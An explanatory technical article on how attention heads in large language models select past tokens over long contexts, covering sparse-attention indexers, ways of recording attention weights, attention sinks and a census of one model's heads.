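# Which past tokens attention heads retrieve over very long contexts, and how stable those tokens are across layers

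## Attention, heads, layers and long contexts

Attention is the operation that lets a language model use earlier text while it processes the current word. For each piece of text, the model computes a weight for every piece before it, and these weights determine how much each earlier piece contributes to the result. In a long document, most of the weight usually falls on a small part of the text. Researchers have reported very different numbers on which part that is and whether it stays the same across the network.

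### Tokens, layers and heads

A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models descend from the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token and appends it to the text. It then repeats the process, and each round is called a generation step.

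Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own learned parameters and so its own weights over the text. The 2017 model had stacks of six layers, with eight heads per attention unit. Current models are much larger. *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on two of them, lists 61 layers of 128 heads for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 78 layers of 64 heads for GLM-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore has 7,808 heads, and each could in principle draw on a different part of the text.

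After the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier positions, so in deeper layers the "token" a head retrieves is really a position. For example, a head in layer 40 that puts its weight on the token "4812" retrieves whatever the previous 39 layers have gathered at that position, which may include much of the surrounding sentence.

### One head and four earlier tokens

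From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query of the current token with the keys of the earlier ones, then mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match. A common analogy, which also appears in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is a memory that one searches by content: keys serve as addresses, values as what is stored there. For one query q the whole operation is

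y = softmax(qK/√d)V

where K holds the keys of the earlier tokens, V holds their values, d is the number of entries in a query or key, and y is the head's output. The product qK gives one score per token, the dot product of q with that token's key.

Suppose a text contains "Gate code: 4812" and the model has later reached "the code is". Let d = 4, so √d = 2, and let the query be (2, 0, 2, 0). All numbers here are invented, and the example leaves out the current token, which also attends to itself in a real model.

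| Earlier token | Key | Dot product with q | Divided by √d | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| code | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| : | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 4812 | (2, 0, 2, 1) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 |

The last two columns show the two steps of the softmax, which raises e to each score and then divides each result by the total, here 65.71. If the first entries of the four values are 1, 0, 5 and 10, the first entry of the output is 0.04 × 1 + 0.11 × 0 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.83 × 10, or about 8.4, compared with 4 for a plain average.

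Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Without the division, "4812" would have received 0.98 of the weight. When one weight is that close to 1, small changes in the scores barely change the output, so the gradients are small and training slows down.

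The concentration comes from the exponential. A token whose scaled score is 2 higher than another's gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight, whatever the other scores are. If the head instead divided each scaled score by the sum of the scores, "4812" would receive a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57.

This is harder in a longer context. If the same token, with its score of 4, is among 100,000 others that all score 0, its weight drops to about 0.0005. It would need a score of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, to get half the weight. So a head that retrieves one fact from a long document has to produce a far higher score than it would need in a short one.

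Real heads concentrate their attention on few tokens, at least at moderate length. In *Kascade*, Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions whose texts averaged 2,300 tokens. In almost every layer and head, the 256 tokens with the highest weights held 95% of the total weight. The exception was the first layer, where attention was spread much more evenly. They also ran the model with attention limited to the highest-weight tokens in each layer after the first, and a few per cent of the tokens were enough to match its normal accuracy on a question-answering test. These texts are short by current standards, though, and 256 tokens is still about a ninth of their average length.

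Softmax divides by the total, so a head's weights must sum to 1. The output is then an average of the values, and its size does not grow with the length of the text. A token can also lose weight merely because another token's score went up. When no earlier token matches the query, the weights must still sum to 1, and much of the weight often goes to a sink, a token such as the first in the text that receives weight without supplying needed content. A few newer designs drop this constraint. Differential Attention, for instance, subtracts one set of weights from another, and the results can be negative, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*.

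The formula so far doesn't depend on word order. Most current models add it with rotary position encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product, only the difference between the query's and key's angles matters, so the score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. The same key can therefore score differently at a distance of 50 tokens than at 50,000.

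### Reading a prompt and writing after it

A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values don't change once the model has computed them. The model can store them in a KV (key-value) cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every generation step. The cache gets large, and Tan and colleagues give its size as twice the product of the number of tokens, layers, key-value heads per layer, entries per head and bytes per entry, since it holds both keys and values.

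Model designers reduce the middle factors. Llama and Qwen models let groups of heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's models go further with multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and computes every head's keys and values from it. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) adopts this method with vectors of 576 numbers. Over 78 layers that comes to 44,928 numbers per token, or, at one byte each, about 9 gigabytes for a text of 200,000 tokens. GLM-5.2, a later model in the family, accepts 1,048,576 tokens, and a text of that length would need 47 gigabytes.

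While a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, and each one attends to all the tokens before it. A prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion query–key comparisons per head, and doubling the prompt quadruples that number. Each generation step takes less computation because there is only one new query, but every head in every layer still compares it with 100,000 stored keys. Deshmukh and colleagues observe that the speed at which a processor can read the keys from memory limits generation, so handling many requests together helps little.

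The difference matters for measuring attention. When a model reads a prompt, each head produces a list of weights for every prompt token, and most of these lists reflect how the model processes the document. In a generation step, each head produces one list, for the token the model is about to write.

### Dense and sparse attention

Dense attention, the scheme described so far, computes a weight for every earlier token. At 100,000 tokens, the 7,808 heads of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2 would compute about 780 million weights in each generation step, nearly all of them close to zero. Sparse attention computes weights only for a selected subset of tokens. The softmax runs over only that subset, so the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. If the head in the example kept only "code" and "4812", their weights would rise from 0.11 and 0.83 to 0.12 and 0.88, and the first entry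 of the output would move from 8.4 to 8.8.

The simplest way to choose the subset is by position, for example the most recent few thousand tokens. This takes little compute but loses distant facts. The GLM-5 Team tested it on their older model GLM-9B by restricting every second layer to the latest 4,096 tokens. On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 6.5, and further training on 190 billion tokens raised it only to 44.9. At 4,000 tokens, where the window covers the whole text, the restricted model lost almost nothing even without the further training. The alternative is to choose tokens by content, separately for each query, which requires guessing which tokens would receive high weights without computing all the weights.

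### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects tokens

DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small scoring module, the indexer, before the attention in each layer. For each token the model processes, the indexer scores every earlier token, and the layer runs ordinary attention over only the 2,048 with the highest scores. That is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text and 0.2% of GLM-5.2's full context length.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, define the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

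I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, which are separate from the main attention's heads. Each indexer head j has a query q(t, j) and a weight w(t, j), both computed from the current token, and all indexer heads share one key k(s) for each earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each comparison takes far less compute than one in the main attention because the formula uses no softmax or value vectors and the query and key vectors are short (128 entries in the GLM-5 family, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*).

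To teach the indexers which tokens to score highly, DeepSeek froze a finished dense model and trained only the indexers for 1,000 steps. Each indexer's target was the attention in its own layer, summed over all heads and rescaled to add up to 1. In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens so that it could adapt to attending to fewer tokens. The GLM-5 Team used 20 billion tokens in this stage to convert their model.

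All heads of a layer share one selection, and its training target was the sum over those heads, so a token that matters greatly to only one of the 128 heads may score poorly. In the second stage, the indexer received a direct training signal only about the tokens it had selected. The 2,048 selected tokens are therefore a good guess at what the layer as a whole would attend to, but they don't show which tokens matter to any one head.

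The guess about which tokens to select is good enough for production use. After the conversion, GLM-5's base model scored 86.0 on one question-answering test at 128,000 tokens, up from 79.7, and 63.0 on another, down from 66.3. The GLM-5 Team calls the method "lossless by construction", but that is too strong, because a token outside the selection contributes nothing to that layer. The results support the weaker claim that losses are small and scores sometimes improve.

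Attention over 2,048 tokens takes the same time however long the text is, but the indexer still has to scan the text, scoring every earlier token in every layer. Dilbaz and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3.2 this scan takes two thirds of a layer's attention time during generation at 128,000 tokens. To reduce this time, GLM-5.2 runs one indexer for every four layers. The other three layers reuse its selection, although, as Raschka stresses, each still computes its own queries and weights over the selected tokens. GLM-5.3 works the same way. DeepSeek has since adopted successor mechanisms: DeepSeek-V4 merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens before scoring them, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares stored keys, values and selections between layers.

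### Agreement between layers, heads and steps

A query's critical tokens are the tokens with the highest attention weights for that query. They can be stable across layers, heads or generation steps. In one generation step, layers 30 and 31 may or may not depend on the same critical tokens. Two heads within layer 30 may also share them or differ. For example, one might be a retrieval head that copies a fact from far back while the other attends to the current sentence. A single head may keep its critical tokens from one generation step to the next or drop them as soon as the next token is generated.

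Existing methods already make assumptions about which tokens heads need. Giving 128 heads one selection assumes that the heads agree, or at least that 2,048 places are enough for all of them. Reusing a selection over four layers assumes that neighbouring layers agree. Other methods look for a new token's critical tokens among those of similar earlier steps, but Tan and colleagues warn that similar queries may require different evidence. Measurements of agreement between layers differ. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *IndexCache* that adjacent layers share 70 to 100% of their selected tokens in a model of 30 billion parameters with DeepSeek's indexers. Dilbaz and colleagues used a stricter measure on GLM-5 and found that two consecutive layers both chose only about a quarter of the tokens that either one chose.

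If critical tokens are stable across layers and steps, a short list of them is a fair first account of which passages a model used to write a sentence. A system can also find that list once and skip the rest of the text in later layers and steps. If the tokens are not stable, the list describes only one layer at one step, and skipping the rest risks dropping a passage that a later layer needs.

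## Recording which past tokens a model attends to

Comparing critical tokens between layers, heads or generation steps requires the attention weights, which the software that runs large models does not normally output. Most of this software uses FlashAttention, which processes the table of queries and keys one block at a time and keeps only the running result. It gives the same output as the ordinary formula but never stores the full table of weights in memory.

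### How much there is to store

For a text of 100,000 tokens, each head has a table of 100,000 by 100,000 attention weights, with one row per query. The sizes below assume 2 bytes per weight and a model with 1,024 heads, such as Mistral-7B.

| Record for 100,000 tokens | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of one head | 100,000 × 100,000 × 2 bytes | 20 GB |
| All weights of 1,024 heads | 1,024 × 20 GB | 20 TB |
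| Queries and keys of one head, 128 entries each | 100,000 × 256 × 2 bytes | 51 MB |
| Weights of 1,024 heads in one generation step | 1,024 × 100,000 × 2 bytes | 0.2 GB |
| Top 256 tokens of each head in that step | 1,024 × 256 × 6 bytes | 1.6 MB |

Half of each head's table consists of zeros, because a token cannot attend to later ones. A program that stores only the other half could use 10 GB per head, but the total for all heads would still be large. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) puts the attention weights of all heads in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, at 3.84 TB, which doesn't match the paper's other numbers. It counts 34 layers of 8 heads, or 272 heads, which at 20 GB each come to 5.4 TB, while 3.84 TB would cover only 192 heads. It is safer to redo the multiplication for one's own model than to copy a published total.

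In the last row, each weight takes 2 bytes and each position takes 4, because 2 bytes cannot hold numbers above 65,535. The record of a 1,000-token answer then takes 1.6 GB instead of 200 GB.

A top-256 record is enough to count the tokens two heads share, and because attention weights sum to 1, it also gives the total weight outside the 256. But it doesn't show how much weight one head puts on another head's tokens if some of them fall outside its own 256. Layer averages are also unreliable, because a token that ranks 300th in every head of a layer is missing from every record, even though it might rank high in the average. Sums across heads or layers therefore have to come before trimming, while that step's full weights are still in memory.

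### Rebuilding the weights

The simplest way to get attention weights is to switch to a slower attention routine that returns them, which works for short texts. For models that read images, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a system that uses the slower routine only where text attends to the image and FlashAttention elsewhere. To save memory, the system mostly keeps weights from layers 11 to 20. That suits its purpose of showing which parts of an image a model used, but these weights couldn't show whether layers 5 and 6 attend to the same tokens.

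For long texts, it is better to save the attention module's inputs and compute only the weights the researcher wants. A hook, which is code that runs whenever a chosen part of the model runs, copies the inputs, and a separate program computes the weights from them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) applies this to a model that controls a robot, where the slower routine would take too long. It rebuilds one head's weights for a few queries with one small matrix multiplication and a softmax.

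*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers the same approach as a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The user lists the layers and heads to record, and the plug-in saves their queries and keys during the run and multiplies them afterwards. The paper's example lists 41 heads of an 8-billion-parameter IBM model and keeps only the last token's query.

With such a plug-in, a single pass can cover a whole session of an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a search engine. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, fed finished sessions back through the models and saved every query and key. One pass is enough because a token's query and key don't depend on later tokens. In their smallest model, only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention, with 16 heads each. The others use a linear variant that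 computes no softmax weights. For 100,000 tokens, the queries and keys of those 8 layers take about 8 GB at 2 bytes a number, while the attention weights would take 2.6 TB.

If the model uses rotary position encoding, the hook has to copy queries and keys after the rotation, or the rebuilt attention weights won't reflect the distance between tokens. Comparing these weights with the slower routine's output on a short text will reveal this mistake.

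### Two shortcuts

The first shortcut is to skip the softmax and save the raw products of query and keys. *TidalDecode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this because softmax preserves order, so the 256 tokens with the highest products in a head also have the highest weights. Calculating the weights also requires saving the softmax's denominator, which is one extra number per head and step.

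Once a researcher averages over heads, ranking tokens by score can give a different order from ranking them by weight. Suppose one head gives three tokens the scaled scores 10, 8 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 6. The average scores are 5, 4.5 and 3, which puts the third token last. The average weights are 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50, which puts it first. Deshmukh and colleagues met a version of this problem when they made groups of queries share one set of tokens. Averaging the query vectors before the softmax, which amounts to averaging the raw products, lowered accuracy as the groups grew. Averaging the weights after the softmax kept accuracy steady, even for groups of 128 queries.

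The second shortcut works only for models with an indexer, because it consists of saving the indexer's selections directly. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Guess-Verify-Refine*, recorded these selections in DeepSeek-V3.2 while it wrote a 2,025-token answer to a coding prompt. At 4 bytes per position, saving 2,048 positions in each of 61 layers takes 0.5 MB per generated token, or about 1 GB for the whole answer.

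Such a record shows which tokens each layer could attend to, but not how much weight each head gave them. Recomputing the weights over the selected tokens supplies this and takes about 32 MB per step. A token's absence from the record is harder to interpret. In the system described in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026), each layer always attends to a few sink positions and the most recent tokens, and the indexer chooses only among the rest. Someone who treated the indexer's selections as a full record would wrongly conclude that the model does not attend to the most recent tokens. Bai and colleagues stress that no layer in DeepSeek's own design computes dense attention any more, so there is no reference for checking what the indexer missed.

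### Which queries to record

The most thorough option is to record every query in a text. Deshmukh and colleagues did this for their question-answering prompts, so they could examine the worst query in each prompt as well as the average. A sample can easily miss a rare query on which two layers disagree completely.

Early queries can skew results because they have fewer past tokens to attend to. The 5,000th token of a long document can attend to at most 5,000 tokens, so an average over all queries describes a history about half as long as the text. When k is large compared with the text, early queries also inflate agreement between layers. In a prompt of 2,300 tokens, about 11% of queries have no more than 256 earlier tokens, so every layer's top 256 contains all of them, and any two layers agree perfectly on these queries. A study should leave these queries out or report them separately.

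Recording only a sample of queries makes it practical to cover longer texts and more heads. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, took 102,400 queries from 100 windows of 2,048 tokens in four novels, and recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. Neighbouring queries tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 queries from one page are weaker evidence than 1,000 from different books. The window length also limits how far back a head can attend. In this sample "far" means at least 65 tokens back, and Oskin did not check whether the heads that attend that far are the same ones that attend beyond 8,000 tokens.

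Zhang and colleagues saved all queries but computed attention weights only for the first token of each block of reasoning, which gave about 5,400 queries from 150 sessions of their smallest model. These queries are well suited to studying how an agent uses old results, because the model has usually just received search results and is about to decide what to do next. There is little reason to expect the same pattern in the middle of a sentence.

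The same question arises when choosing whether to record queries from the prompt or from the generated text. A prompt supplies far more queries than a short answer, but every generated token can attend to the whole document. The generated tokens are the ones to record when studying which passages a model used to write a sentence. If the finished text is run through the model again, recording a generated token takes no more compute than recording a prompt token.

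### Stream: pruning links before analysing them

Stream, an algorithm by Rosser and colleagues, avoids building the full table. It groups queries and keys into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens, or roughly a sentence. For each block of queries, it keeps a fixed number of key blocks, say six. To find them, it cuts the text into six equal stretches, halves each one, scores the twelve halves, and keeps the best six. It then repeats the halving and scoring until each remaining stretch is one block long. A half's score is the largest product between any query in the query block and any key in the half's first block. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, and computing time grows only slightly faster than that.

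Stream uses a second search to choose how many blocks to keep. It runs the model with only the kept links and looks for the smallest number of blocks at which the model still produces the same two consecutive tokens as it did before pruning. The first three layers stay dense because their attention is more spread out. Although the test checks only two tokens, Rosser and colleagues report that a model that passes it typically reproduces the entire output.

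Stream removed 97 to 99% of the links between tokens on reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On needle tests of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90 to 96%, and the path to the hidden fact remained visible. For the reasoning traces, the pruned record took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full tables. Removing links accounts for a factor of only 33 to 100, and the rest comes mainly from storing one entry for each block of 32 by 32 tokens. Because it stores blocks, the method fits on consumer graphics cards but can't show which word in a sentence drew the attention.

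Stream can also miss relevant links. One block stands in for a whole stretch of text, so the search may discard a stretch early if the relevant sentence is near its end. Every query block keeps the same number of key blocks, so queries late in the text lose a larger share of their links. With heavier pruning, Rosser and colleagues saw retrieval fail for needles late in texts of more than 8,000 tokens. Their longest test had 20,000 tokens, so the case for using Stream at 100,000 or a million tokens rests on how its compute and memory use grow, not on results at those lengths. A sensible approach is to use Stream to find candidate passages and then recompute the exact weights for the few queries that matter.

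### Comparing runs on the same text

It is hard to test whether a model picks the same tokens with sparse attention as with dense attention if both versions write freely, because they soon produce different text. Position 100,050 might hold a name in one run and a comma in the other. A difference in critical tokens could then come from either the attention method or the text.

The remedy is teacher forcing, in which the model processes existing text and the researcher ignores the words it would have chosen. Wang and colleagues logged what their agents wrote while every layer with an indexer chose which past tokens to attend to. They then replayed this text with fewer layers choosing, and measured how much worse the model predicted each next token. Bai and colleagues likewise used the same stored batches of text to test every arrangement of layers that select tokens and layers that reuse a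 selection.

Wang and colleagues point out that replay cannot show how a setting changes later text, tool calls or task success. A small difference in attention that changes one word in a replay could lead an agent to open the wrong file in a live run. They used replay only to give their system a starting point, then trained it on live tasks.

Comparing different models is even harder. Two tokenisers may split the same text differently, so token positions don't line up and researchers have to compare passages instead. Zhang and colleagues used the same list of 150 sessions for three combinations of model and search tool, but the number of reasoning steps ranged from about 2,700 to 5,400. The models therefore had different histories to attend to, which partly explains the differences in their attention.

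### Choosing the test texts

| Text | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Needle test | Whether a head reaches a known place at a chosen distance | The fact often stands out from its surroundings |
| Question answering over documents | Whether attention falls on passages marked as evidence | Answers are short, so there are few generation steps |
| Report from many sources | How attention moves between sources over a long answer | There is rarely a certain record of which passage supported which sentence |
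| Coding session | How attention changes when a file or error message arrives | The same name or line may occur in many places |
| Reasoning trace | Whether the model returns to its own earlier steps | Much of the history is the model's own writing |

Needle tests allow the most control. Yang and colleagues used 100 of them at 100,000 tokens to compare layers. The needle's wording matters as well as its position. The older open models that Oskin tested could retrieve a distant fact when the question shared a word with it, but rarely when the question only described it. A test whose question repeats the needle's key word therefore measures an easier kind of retrieval than most real questions require.

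When a model writes a report, its citations can serve as rough labels for the relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues had their search agents cite the lines behind each answer, and used those lines where a benchmark did not mark the relevant documents. They call this a weaker substitute. A model may use a passage without citing it, or cite one it hardly used.

Most of the history in coding and search sessions comes from tools. In Zhang and colleagues' search sessions, tool output made up over 85% of the text by the end. Wang and colleagues expect the relevant tokens to change slowly while an agent writes and abruptly when a new error message arrives, so a recording of only one stretch of steady writing could make critical tokens look more stable than they are. Cheng and colleagues' 2,025 steps come from a single prompt, which is enough to test a faster selection routine but gives little evidence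 of how much sessions differ.

Reasoning traces do not come with the evidence marked, but a researcher can label the steps. Rosser and colleagues had another model label each 32-token block by its role, such as planning, calculating or checking. They also chose ten problems that the model under study solved in 25 to 75% of attempts. Long traces on hard problems are useful for studying stability over many generation steps, but studying how a model reads a long document requires a long document in the context.

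## Sorting the attended tokens into sinks, nearby text and distant text

After recording a head's attention, the researcher sorts the attended tokens. The head's critical tokens usually include one or more sinks, some tokens from the current sentence and sometimes text from far back. Only the distant tokens can show whether the model uses its long context. The sinks have to be removed first because they hold so much attention mass that they distort every other token's share, and because they raise the measured agreement between any two layers that attend to the same sinks. The researcher can then group the remaining tokens by their distance from the current token and by what they share with it.

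### How researchers found sinks

In 2019 several researchers noticed heads that put most of their weight on tokens with no useful content, a pattern they called "null attention" or "no-op" (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, in which Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to let chatbots run indefinitely while storing only the latest keys and values. They tested this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

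Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position, rather than their content, explained nearly all of the effect.

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token matches the query. The first tokens can absorb the excess weight because nearly every later query can attend to them. Deleting them damages the head's output because the softmax rescales the remaining weights. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a sink, removing the sink multiplies every other weight by ten.

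Weight on a sink also adds little to the output. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. A head that puts nearly all its weight there is nearly switched off. Barbero and colleagues describe one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the marker that opens the text.

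### Measuring sinks

Two common measures of attention sinks give very different numbers. One is sink mass, the average weight that queries give to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) leaves out the first query, which can attend only to itself. It cites Qiu and colleagues, who found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model took 46.7% of the mass on average and 83% in one layer.

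Sink rate is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. Gu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 and found sinks in 97% of Mistral-7B's heads on texts of 64 tokens. The rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so rates from different lengths aren't comparable. It also depends on the threshold. Barbero and colleagues used 0.8 and found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

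Both measures miss sinks at other positions, such as newlines and full stops. Under Oskin's broader rule, sinks are the opening marker, the first 64 positions of the text, all newlines, and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention mass in a window. This catches more sinks but can also misclassify content, such as a character's name that most of a page refers back to.

An unusually long vector is another clue that a token is a sink. At layer 2 of Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the opening marker's vector is 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's is 712 times as long. But length alone is not a reliable test. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a normalisation step to one of them. This reduced the largest activations from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the sink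 rate, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%.

Oskin provides better evidence with an intervention. It took the attention given to sinks by heads in layers 0 and 8 and spread it evenly over the latest 64 tokens. Predictions were worse than with those heads switched off entirely, which fits the view that attention to sinks keeps a head mostly inactive and does not gather information.

### Why models learn sinks

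Most accounts attribute sinks at least partly to softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which lacks this constraint, no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a related result for a toy task in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If a softmax head keeps some weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, it must learn values close to zero for those tokens, which leaves it nothing to average when the trigger arrives. A one-layer softmax model with almost no error therefore has to put almost all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. Attention with ReLU in place of softmax solves the task without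 a sink.

Researchers disagree more about what large models gain from sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much attention layers mix information across tokens, because repeated averaging can make the tokens' vectors too alike. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the opening marker. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with 128-token contexts but many with longer ones.

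Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the maximum training context length made little difference to the sink rate, which was 42% for contexts of up to 256 tokens and 46% for up to 4,096. When the training loss covered only positions after the first 1,024 or 2,048, the rate fell to between 1% and 13%. They conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. Barbero and colleagues also describe sinks as a way to reduce a head's effect. Sun and colleagues' models were about 60 times larger and trained on 20 times as many tokens, so their result is probably the better guide to large models.

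If so, a model with a more direct way to reduce a head's output should need fewer sinks. Sun and colleagues added a gate that scales each head's output according to the current input. The sink rate fell to 4.5%, and perplexity stayed about the same. Rizwan and colleagues cite work in which a similar gate cut the first token's attention mass from 46.7% to 4.8%. They could not reproduce this in models of about a million parameters, so tiny models are a poor guide to this effect.

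Other fixes are less complete. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes giving each head its own learnable sink, but the first token still received substantial weight in several heads. Sinks also arise differently in different models. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the first token's weight rises sharply at about layer 2, when its vector becomes very long. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three components, and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these. Researchers therefore need to measure sinks in each model rather than reuse a list of layers or a threshold from another.

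### A census of one model's attention

The fullest sorting of attention so far is Oskin's census of November 2026, which uses the recordings of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token windows of novels. Sinks received about 60% of the raw attention mass, ranging from 35 to 39% at layers 0 and 13 to 84% at layer 2. Oskin assigned the rest to twelve operations, based on the attended token's position relative to the current one.

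| Operation | Share of the mass outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 8 back | 18.1% |
| Tokens 9 to 16 back | 6.4% |
| Tokens 17 to 64 back | 12.7% |
| Start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| Numbers and formatting | 3.2% |
| Matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| Token after an earlier occurrence of the current one (induction) | 3.4% |
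| An earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| Token before that occurrence | 1.0% |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| None of these: function words 65 or more back | 17.3% |

The first five rows are nearby text and add up to about half of the non-sink attention. Because sinks receive 60% of all attention, distant content words get only about 7% of the total.

The "distant" tokens in the table can be as close as the previous paragraph. No query could look back more than 2,047 tokens, so the census doesn't measure how the shares change at 100,000 tokens. A longer text has more distant tokens, and Oskin notes that both the sink share and the share of distant content depend on the window's length. Code, legal documents and agent sessions repeat names and lines far more often than novels do, so their mix could easily be different.

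Distant tokens together receive a fair amount of attention mass, but each one receives very little. In the middle of a window, about 65 local tokens share 52.5% of the non-sink mass and about 900 distant ones share 35.7%, so an average local token receives roughly 20 times as much as an average distant one. An 18.4% share for distant content could come from a few sharp retrievals or from small weights spread over hundreds of words.

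Distant function words, such as commas and articles, seem to work like weak sinks. The heads that attend to them most are in layer 0, and the tokens those heads attend to barely help predict the next token. If these words belong with the sinks, about two thirds of Mistral-7B's attention mass on these novels goes to tokens that supply little or no content.

The census also makes heads hard to label, and attention mass alone doesn't identify the ones that fetch useful text. Distant content was the largest single operation for 490 heads, but the median head's largest operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink mass. By Oskin's criteria, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The overall mix hardly changed with depth, with distant content at 18 to 19% in every group of layers.

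### Heads that copy from an earlier occurrence

To find those heads, Oskin tested whether the attended tokens help to forecast the model's output. For each of the five largest operations, Oskin took the 16 heads that carried most of its mass and turned their attention into a rule. If the current token is "the", for example, the rule finds the earlier "the" that the heads attend to and predicts the token that followed it. Oskin added each rule to a fixed forecaster based on word counts and measured how much more often the combination matched Mistral-7B's top choice for the next token.

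Only the rule for distant content beat simple controls. Oskin calls the 16 distant-content heads "reader heads". To avoid choosing and testing heads on the same text, Oskin chose them on half of the novels, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads were chosen both times, whereas random choice would give an overlap of about 0.25 heads. All 13 are in layers 15 to 22, roughly the middle of the model's 32 layers.

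The rule made a prediction at 10 to 20% of positions and raised agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Part of that gain comes simply from copying some earlier occurrence, so Oskin compared other ways of choosing one:

| How the rule chose the earlier occurrence | Gain in the two directions, in points |
|---|---|
| The 16 reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| Attention of all 1,024 heads, without sinks | 0.77 and 0.38 |
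| Best of four text-only methods | about 0.96 |
| Most recent occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| Random occurrence | 0.30 and 0.49 |

One of the text-only methods picks the occurrence whose preceding words best match the current ones. The reader heads did better because they also find occurrences in different surroundings. In one example, the text has reached "to pay the", and the heads attend to "to tell the coach" in the same chariot scene. When the heads were right and this method was wrong, the occurrence the heads chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text. The median distance to these occurrences was 72 tokens in one direction of the test and 127 in the other, so most of these reads are not very distant.

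The heads also respond to repeated phrases. Oskin compared each token's weight with the head's average at the same distance. Across all heads, a token that followed an earlier copy of the current token received 1.7 times the average, and a token that followed a copy of the latest two tokens received 3.8 times. For one reader head in layer 18, the ratios were 21 and 176.

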